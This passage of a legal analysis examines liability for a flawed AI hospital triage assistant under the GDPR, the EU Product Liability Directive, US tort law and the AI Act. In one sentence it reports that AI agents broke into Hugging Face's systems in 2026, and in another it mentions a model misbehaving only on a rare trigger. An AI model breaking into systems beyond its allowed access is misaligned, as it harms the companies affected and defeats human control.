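| Party in the triage case | Likely role | When it owes compensation under Article 82 |
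|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Controller | The processing infringes the GDPR and causes damage, and the hospital cannot show that it was in no way responsible |
| Vendor | Processor | It breaches a processor's duties or departs from the hospital's lawful instructions, and this causes damage |
| Developer that hosts the model and deletes each request | Sub-processor | As for the vendor |
| Developer that reuses requests to train a model | Controller for the reuse | The reuse infringes the GDPR and causes damage |
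| Developer whose open-weight model the hospital runs itself | Normally neither, for the hospital's processing | Normally never, for that processing |

When several controllers or processors are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards the patient €300,000 and attributes 40% of the responsibility to the hospital, 40% to the vendor and 20% to the developer. The patient can collect everything from the hospital, which can then claim €120,000 from the vendor and €60,000 from the developer. If the vendor is bankrupt, the hospital ends up paying €240,000.

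It is unclear how a court should set those percentages. The CJEU held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that joint responsibility does not necessarily mean equal responsibility, and the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *What is next after the ECJ ruling on "Joint Control"* that it was unclear what exactly the Court meant. The Court has since repeated that each party's level of responsibility depends on its involvement and the circumstances of the case. This lets judges consider what each party knew, even though knowledge does not decide who is a controller.

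Fines depend more directly on knowledge. In the Lithuanian case and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), decided on the same day, the CJEU held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A controller that did not realise it was breaking the law can still be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. Under the GDPR, control therefore determines who is responsible, and something like the should-have-known rule determines whether that party can be fined.

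### When only the supplier can explain the result

Access to information can also affect who counts as having made a decision. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

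The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. The CJEU was also concerned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe an explanation but generally would not have the information needed to give it.

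This reasoning is close to the access rule, since it places the duty to explain on the party that can explain. But it does not fully fit the triage case, because SCHUFA was already the controller of its own scoring, while the vendor ranks patients on the hospital's behalf. The *SCHUFA* ruling would therefore not make the vendor responsible in place of the hospital. It would mainly stop the hospital from relying on the nurse's confirmation. If nurses almost always accept the ranking, a court could treat the ranking itself as the decision, and the hospital would need one of the narrow exceptions that Article 22 allows for health data.

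It might then have to explain the ranking to the patient. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

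If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. The CJEU rejected a national rule that generally excluded access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, but the GDPR right already places a serious obligation on any controller that buys its decisions from an outside supplier.

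The hospital could answer part of the patient's question without seeing the model's weights, by running her case again with a longer note and finding that the ranking changed. That would tell her which input mattered, but not why the model responded to the note's length. So the judgment gives controllers a stronger reason to test their systems from outside than to demand research into their internal workings. Outside testing also helps only if somebody thinks to vary the note's length. An explanation that mentioned only her age and symptoms would be easy to understand but would miss the fault.

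### Who can identify the patient

A party's access to information can even determine whether the GDPR applies to it. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The Board sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

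The CJEU held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. They may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the Board still had to tell people about the recipient, because the Court judged that duty from the Board's position when it collected the comments. The judgment interpreted the separate regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same concept of personal data as the GDPR.

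If the hospital replaced patients' names with codes and removed other identifying details before sending the notes, it would keep all its duties as controller. If the developer could not identify anyone, it might fall outside the GDPR for those notes, in which case it would not even be a processor. But identifying details are difficult to remove from free-text medical notes. *IAB Europe* also limits the argument. The association could not identify users from the coded strings alone, but the Court still treated the strings as personal data because the association could require its members to supply the missing information.

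In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the change went beyond the Court's case law. The change could let a supplier reduce its duties by arranging to know less. But a supplier that cannot identify patients also poses less of a threat to their privacy, which the GDPR exists to protect.

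### A duty to look before publishing

The CJEU's December 2025 *Russmedia* ruling went furthest in requiring those in control to find things out. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then ruled for Russmedia, reasoning that it only hosted its users' content, and the court hearing a further appeal referred questions to the CJEU.

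Russmedia had not written the advertisement and did not know it was false, but the Court held that it was a controller because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Its terms allowed it to copy, modify, distribute and remove users' content without giving a reason, and it let people advertise anonymously. Korpisaari (2026) explains in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that the marketplace operator and the advertiser could be joint controllers, and that the operator could not use the hosting exemption to limit its GDPR duties.

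The Court then held that, before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person has explicitly consented or that another exception applies. The operator must also take measures against unlawful copying by other websites.

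These duties apply because the operator knows or ought to know that users will, in general, post advertisements containing sensitive data, even if it does not know about any particular advertisement. In terms of the philosophers' dispute about John and the treadmill, the Court required only foresight of a general kind of harm. Russmedia was responsible because it had control, and how much it had to check depended on what it could foresee in general. Its liability was not strict, since a controller can show that its security measures were appropriate even if someone copied the data unlawfully.

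Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) calls the ruling controversial because Russmedia could be liable even though it had removed the content when asked. Commentary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, objects that the Court moved very quickly from calling Russmedia a controller to deriving specific screening duties from general principles. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, had considered Russmedia only a processor for the data in its users' advertisements. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), commentators also disagree about how far the judgment applies to cases with different facts.

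The developer in the triage case is in a different position. Russmedia made data available to the whole internet and reserved wide rights to exploit them, whereas the developer returns a ranking to one customer and deletes the request. A developer that reserved the right to reuse patient notes would look more like Russmedia. The analogy is stronger for the hospital, which is a controller in any case. It ought to know that language models make mistakes about patients, so it has to plan for those mistakes before it uses a model.

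### Asking how a model was trained

The EDPB has also considered what an organisation should find out about a model that somebody else trained. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority, covers models trained on personal data. Even if such a model stores numbers instead of records, the EDPB regards it as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether someone examines the model directly or queries it.

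Suppose the developer trained the model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data. A different company that deploys it as a controller should appropriately assess whether its development involved unlawful processing. The EDPB suggests considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed where the deployment poses greater risks. If the model is anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not affect that use. If the deployer processes personal data, as a hospital would, the GDPR still applies to that processing.

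Under the opinion, deployers should find out something they usually cannot see. The hospital would have to rely on the developer's documentation, public decisions and answers to its questions. Those questions could still put pressure on the developer, particularly if many customers asked them. But they concern whether the training data was lawful, and a model trained entirely on lawful data could still underrate patients with short notes.

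### How much pressure reaches the developer

The same mismatch limits how far Articles 28 and 82 can help the triage patient. The "sufficient guarantees" that the hospital must obtain cover data protection, not whether the model ranks patients correctly, and the right to audit a processor does not include a right to study the model's activations. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, but its preamble only says that product makers "should be encouraged" to do the same.

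To win compensation, the patient would need to show that an infringement of the GDPR caused the damage to her heart. She could argue that the ranking breached the requirement that personal data be accurate, although a mistaken medical judgement is not obviously inaccurate data. A better argument may be that the hospital failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. An assessment that included a trial with short notes would probably have exposed the fault. Even if that argument succeeded, her claim would be mainly against the hospital, which could recover from the vendor or the developer under Article 82 only if they had breached their own duties.

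Article 28 requires processors to help with impact assessments, but only "taking into account the nature of processing and the information available to the processor". A developer that has never tested how its model judges urgency has little information to provide. The hospital could use its contract to demand such tests, to make the vendor demand them from the developer, and to claim compensation for its losses if either company fails to provide them. Whether the hospital succeeds depends on its bargaining power and whether it knows what to ask for.

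The GDPR can also discourage a developer from looking for its model's errors. The developer in the triage case deletes each request, which protects patients' privacy and keeps the developer a sub-processor with limited liability, but also removes the records that might have revealed the problem with short notes. If it kept those records to study its model's mistakes for its own purposes, it would probably become a controller and need a legal ground for using health data. The hospital can reduce this conflict by instructing the vendor and the developer to check a limited sample of rankings on its behalf, so both remain processors while they look for errors.

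## Who answers under product liability law?

In the triage case, the GDPR puts most of the responsibility on the hospital, which uses the assistant, but product liability law starts with the companies that make it. Under the EU's new rules, the vendor answers first for the patient's injury, the developer may be liable alongside it, and the hospital is normally not liable.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It entitles people harmed by a defective product to compensation without proof that anyone was at fault, but they must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985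 directive continues to govern older ones.

Product liability is strict, and it mostly falls on whoever controls the product. Courts do not consider what the manufacturer knew when deciding whether a product was defective, but knowledge does matter in the rules on evidence and in one important defence.

### Software and its makers

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive lists software as a product, and under its preamble, software counts whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Anyone who develops software is a manufacturer, including a provider of AI systems under the AI Act. A company that puts its own name on something another company built is also a manufacturer, so the vendor qualifies on both grounds.

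Information is not a product, and the preamble gives e-books and "mere source code" as examples. Published model weights function as a program when somebody runs them, so a developer's argument that they are only a file of numbers would look weak.

The model inside the triage assistant is a component, even though the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The vendor is liable for a defective component it built into its product, and so is the component's maker. If the developer is based outside the EU, the company that imports the model or the developer's authorised representative in the EU is also liable. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

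A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, and using the product commercially in the EU can be enough to bring it under the directive. A developer that only runs a model internally is therefore not automatically exempt.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers software that a company gives away. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian firms, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. The same doubt applies to open-weight models from commercial developers.

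### Which harms count

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. The patient's heart damage qualifies. National law decides whether she can also claim for pain and suffering.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. The directive would not let those customers recover the money from the company that sold the agent. Only natural persons can be victims under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into has no claim either.

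### Control for as long as updates are possible

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. That defence was less suited to software than to household appliances, because a manufacturer can keep changing software after it goes on sale.

The new directive therefore relies on "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control when it installs or modifies something in the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. During that time, it is liable for defects that arise later from its software, from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule bases responsibility almost entirely on control, since the power to change the product is enough.

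The rule is hard on the vendor in the triage case. The vendor had agreed to let the developer update the model, so if the newer version introduced the fault, the vendor is liable for a change it neither made nor tested. But the developer had notified the vendor of the change, and the vendor could have repeated its tests.

A developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, which arguably gives it continuing control over copies it can no longer reach. But the preamble excludes liability for a missing safety update if the product's owner failed to install an available one. This exclusion would not protect the developer if the weights had been defective from the start.

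The preamble also covers products that learn, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". For legal purposes, this rejects Matthias's conclusion that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. The executive in Matthias's example, stranded by a lift that learns, would still get no compensation, because a missed meeting is a purely financial loss.

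### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

A party that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law usually defines which modifications are substantial. Where it does not, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard.

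Suppose the hospital downloaded a general-purpose open-weight model, fine-tuned it on patient records and used it for triage. If the developer had not foreseen that use, the hospital would probably count as the manufacturer. It could defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

That defence makes sense for a garage that replaced a car's brakes and can point to a faulty engine. But fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a network, so there may be no separate part to point to. The hospital's best evidence would be the original model's results on the same cases. If that model also underrated patients with short notes, the fault was probably there before the fine-tuning.

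The developer may remain liable if it agreed to the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, the developer authorises the change, so it probably keeps control and remains liable. An open-weight licence that allows modification could have the same effect, which would make the developer liable for versions it has never seen. A court might avoid that result by analogy with the preamble, under which a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one.

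An update, or an AI system's continuous learning, can also be a substantial modification. Under the preamble, the changed system counts as a new product from the time of the modification. An assistant first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 changed it enough.

### Getting evidence out of the developer

Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The patient could request the vendor's test cases and the developer's evaluation results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may see the documents. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

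If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a company that has found a fault gains little by hiding its records. The rule is less effective against a company that never looked for faults. According to the preamble, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, but a new study of the model's internal workings would go well beyond that. The patient's experts could ask to examine the model themselves, since the weights are at the developer's disposal, but the weights are also likely to be among the developer's most valuable trade secrets.

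Article 10 partly closes this gap. Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link. The court must then presume whatever she cannot prove, whether one or both, as long as she shows it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning and cases where a claimant would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. She does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make her case difficult.

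The investigators' comparison of long and short notes would probably be enough to show that a defect was likely. The vendor and the developer could then try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the assistant had ranked this patient low for some other reason. That would be easier for a developer that understood its model, so the presumption gives developers some reason to research their models beforehand.

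A claimant has two more direct routes to a presumption of defect. One is to show that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, such as a legal requirement to keep logs. The other is to show an "obvious malfunction", such as the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A single wrong ranking is less obviously a malfunction, because experienced nurses also misjudge patients.

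### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The main judgment on this development-risk defence is the CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), which interpreted the 1985 directive.

The British version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence. The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive, but it explained the test. The manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went on the market would not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge and the usual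 practice in its industry do not matter.

This is stricter than the should-have-known rule. Under the Court's wording, a manufacturer loses the defence if an accessible method could have found the fault, even if no careful competitor would have paid to use it. A developer that never applied a published interpretability method is therefore treated the same as one that applied it and ignored the result.

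The Court left the meaning of "accessible" to national courts. Its Advocate General had suggested that even one isolated expert opinion could defeat the defence, but that research published by an academic in Manchuria only in a local Chinese-language journal could not. A commentary on Mondaq notes that digital search was still at an early stage in 1997. With modern search and translation, few published findings are as hard to reach as the Manchurian research in that example.

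Courts have disagreed about whether the defence applies when people know of a risk but cannot tell which products it affects. The English judgment in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, discusses two European cases. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence for a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack that the factory's seven inspections had missed. A court in Amsterdam accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because the donor had caught the virus too recently for a test to detect. The English case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. The judge agreed with the German court and held that a supplier that knew of the risk could not rely on being unable to find the infected bags.

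Language models are known to make mistakes that nobody can predict individually. If a court defined the defect as that general unreliability, the German and English reasoning would defeat the defence for almost any AI product. If it defined the defect as the specific fault, the defence could still succeed where no accessible method would have revealed that fault, for instance where a model misbehaved only in response to a rare trigger. A court deciding how to describe the defect would therefore face the philosophers' disagreement over how much John had to foresee. The choice of definition does not matter in the triage case, because anyone could have found the specific fault by shortening the test notes.

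The new directive may also change the date at which courts assess knowledge. The defence now refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. One passage of the preamble repeats both options, but another mentions only the period of control. If courts look at the whole period of control, a developer that hosts a model will have to keep up with research for as long as the model runs. A method published in 2028 could then end the defence for a model released in 2027. Manufacturers will probably argue that "or" lets them rely on the earlier date.

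### Findings that only the laboratory has

If the developer's interpretability researchers had discovered that the model treats short notes as a sign of low urgency, but the company had not published the finding, it might not count as accessible knowledge. The judge in the blood case, Mr Justice Burton, suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research "retained within the laboratory or research department of a particular company", though he did not have to decide the point.

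His suggestion makes sense for companies other than the developer. The vendor could not have read the developer's private research, so a court should not hold that research against the vendor. But if the suggestion also protected the developer, the developer could know about a defect, keep quiet and then plead that it was scientifically impossible to find. Such a defence would be more lenient than the actual-knowledge rule. A better reading is that findings are accessible to the company that made them. Under the preamble, the manufacturer's actual knowledge is not the test, but that principle is meant to stop manufacturers from pleading ignorance.

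Even on this reading, the defence slightly rewards ignorance. A developer that invents a new method and uses it to find a fault loses the defence for that fault, while a competitor that does no such research keeps the defence until somebody publishes the method. This applies only to faults that existing public methods cannot reveal, but new interpretability research is most valuable for finding those faults.

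### The triage companies under the directive

The patient has a strong claim against the vendor. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including the behaviour of distracted users, and a busy nurse typing a short note is easy to foresee. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. A warning that the assistant can make mistakes would not be enough, because under the preamble a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers.

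The developer has a better chance of avoiding liability. It can argue that a general-purpose model is not defective merely because it is poor at triage. A component maker also has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product maker's instructions. The outcome might depend on whether the model underrates short notes even without the vendor's standing instructions. If it does, the developer would have to argue that nobody should expect a general-purpose model to judge urgency safely, which would be harder if it had advertised the model for medical use.

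| Party | Position under the directive | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Manufacturer of the assistant | Liable, because a simple test would have revealed the fault |
| Developer of the hosted model | Manufacturer of a component | Liable if the model itself was defective and the fault did not come from the vendor's design or instructions |
| Hospital that only uses the assistant | Neither manufacturer nor seller | Not liable under the directive, but possibly negligent under national law |
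| Hospital that substantially modifies an open-weight model | Manufacturer of the modified product | Liable, unless the fault lies in a part the modification did not affect |

If the vendor and the developer are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, as under the GDPR, and national law governs how they share the cost. Mistakes by the hospital or the nurse do not reduce what the two companies owe the patient.

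### Foreseeable risk in American law

American product liability law varies by state, but it generally depends more on what a manufacturer could foresee. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that Burton quotes, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced "the foreseeable risks of harm" and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. Claims for failure to warn also depend on foreseeable risk. Manufacturers are liable regardless of care mainly for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. The triage fault affects every copy of the assistant, so a court would probably call it a design defect.

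A design claim in the United States is therefore close to the should-have-known rule. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to go further and impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while standards of reasonable practice are still emerging. Even so, Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

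The learned-intermediary doctrine, which American courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, can shift responsibility to a professional. A manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not usually have to warn the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risk for that person. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the doctrine to triage software. The vendor could argue that it only had to warn the hospital's clinicians, but the nurse would not have known to write longer notes from a general notice that the assistant makes mistakes. Without a more specific warning, applying the doctrine would make her the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

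*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", helps the injured person instead. It allows a court to infer negligence if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argues, a court can infer fault without examining the underlying data. She thinks frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contribute to the harm.

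The inference would be weaker in the triage case because patients sometimes receive the wrong ranking even when everyone takes care, and because three organisations shared control. The California Supreme Court relaxed the control requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court allowed the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had controlled his body or the instruments, and left them to explain what had happened. Courts have been cautious about extending that ruling, but it shows how the law can press a group for an explanation when its members know more than the victim.

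### Twenty-seven national laws

Every EU member state must implement the directive in national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since adopted its law and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

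If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, and the development-risk defence is one of those exceptions. According to the law firm Covington (2025), whose survey runs to August 2026, Finland's draft omits the defence, while nine other countries are keeping it, some with exceptions for particular sectors. A state that wants to abolish the defence now may do so only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest. It could conceivably choose medical AI, and producers of those products could then no longer avoid liability by showing that science could not have discovered the defect.

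The evidence rules also differ. Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order new documents that compile existing information. Finland's draft covers only how a party presents evidence that already exists, and it rules out fines to enforce such orders. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a threshold lower than "excessive difficulties" for the complexity presumptions, which may conflict with the directive.

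### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new rules do little for someone whose complaint is against the hospital, or whose loss is purely financial. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. A document from the Council of the European Union describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. The directive would have made existing national claims easier to prove, without making any new party liable.

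Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant showed a relevant fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that it did. For example, if the patient proved that the hospital had negligently skipped a required check on the assistant, she might not have had to prove exactly how that led to her ranking.

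The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The dispute resumed after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable for harm like the maker of an exploding phone charger. She wants a new law that also covers AI testing and development.

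Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect, and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also defended the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the centre-right is not united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir in an interview that the German conservative Axel Voss is among the members who see gaps in the law.

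Kokalari's argument is stronger for preventing harm than for compensating it, since a regulator's fine does not pay the victim. In her comparison, Van Sparrentak overlooks that the new product liability directive will hold the seller of a dangerous AI product liable much as it does the maker of a charger. The Hugging Face incident better supports her demand to cover testing. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot claim under the directive and must rely on national law, under which it may need to prove fault in a test that only the developer could observe.

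## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between providers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act, which Kokalari considers a full rulebook, mainly aims to prevent harm. It sets duties for the companies that make and use AI systems, and authorities can fine companies that neglect them. It does not give injured people a claim for damages.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act offers individuals little directly beyond the right to complain to the supervising authority and to demand an explanation of certain decisions. To get compensation, the patient in the triage case would have to rely on product liability or national law. A breach of the Act's safety requirements could help her product liability claim, since it can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

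The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. When setting the amount, authorities consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and whether it reported the breach itself.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

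The provider supplies a system or model under its own name, even if somebody else developed it or the provider supplies it for free. An organisation that develops a system for its own use also counts as a provider. The deployer uses the system professionally, under its own authority.

The Act defines providers and deployers without referring to what they know. A company that orders a system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if only the contractor understands how the system works. The Act therefore starts from the rule that responsibility falls on whoever controls the system.

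Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products or their safety components. The others serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. In the triage case, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, the hospital is its deployer, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The nurse has no separate role because she uses the assistant under the hospital's authority.

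The vendor could not avoid these duties by requiring a nurse to confirm every ranking. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft guidelines from the European Commission, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a human reviewer does not change the provider's intended purpose for the system. That purpose determines the classification, and the provider sets it through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The developer's model is not a high-risk system merely because somebody could use it for triage.

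### Which rules already apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply that August. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
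| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

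EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office also supervises many systems that companies build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the triage assistant, because its vendor and developer are separate companies.

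Annex III lists triage, so the vendor and the hospital should have to comply from December 2027. If the assistant is also a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the vendor might argue that its deadline is August 2028. The amending regulation does not expressly state which date applies to a system in both groups.

The rules on monitoring, incident reporting and explanations lie outside the postponed sections, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is also postponed, so the rules probably have little effect before December 2027.

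Systems that reach the market before the relevant date remain exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, further units of the same model are also exempt, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the product safer. To see how the full duties would work, suppose the vendor first launches the triage assistant in 2029.

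### What the vendor would have to find out

Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must assess the risks of normal use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before release, it must test the assistant against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. It must then change the design to reduce the risks it has found as far as technically feasible. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information.

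Under Article 10, test data must also take account of the setting where customers will use the system, including how people behave there. The vendor probably breached both articles, because it never tested short notes, which are normal in a busy emergency department. Its staff's failure to think of this would not excuse the vendor. Whoever controls the system has to look for the danger, and something like the should-have-known rule determines how hard they have to look.

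The provider's other duties run alongside those of the deployer:

| | Vendor, as provider | Hospital, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and keep it for 10 years | Use the vendor's information in its data protection impact assessment |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
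| Data | Use test data that suit the setting | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Informing others | Supply clear and complete instructions | Tell patients that it uses the system |
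| Danger | Correct, withdraw or disable the system, and report serious incidents | Suspend use, and inform the vendor and the authority |

### From the instructions to the hospital

Article 13 links the two sets of duties through the vendor's instructions. These must state how accurate the assistant is and describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also specify what input the assistant needs. Article 26 requires the hospital to use and monitor the assistant according to those instructions.

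If the vendor had found the fault, it could have told hospitals that the assistant was unreliable with notes of fewer than 50 words. The vendor's inside knowledge would then have given hospitals a rule they could follow, and a hospital that kept accepting 10-word notes would have breached Article 26.

The hospital could also have followed the vendor's instructions perfectly while the patient waited four hours, because the vendor did not know about the fault and so did not mention it. If the hospital is a public body or provides public services, the Act also requires it to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. But the hospital must base its account of the risks partly on the vendor's instructions, so the assessment could miss the fault too.

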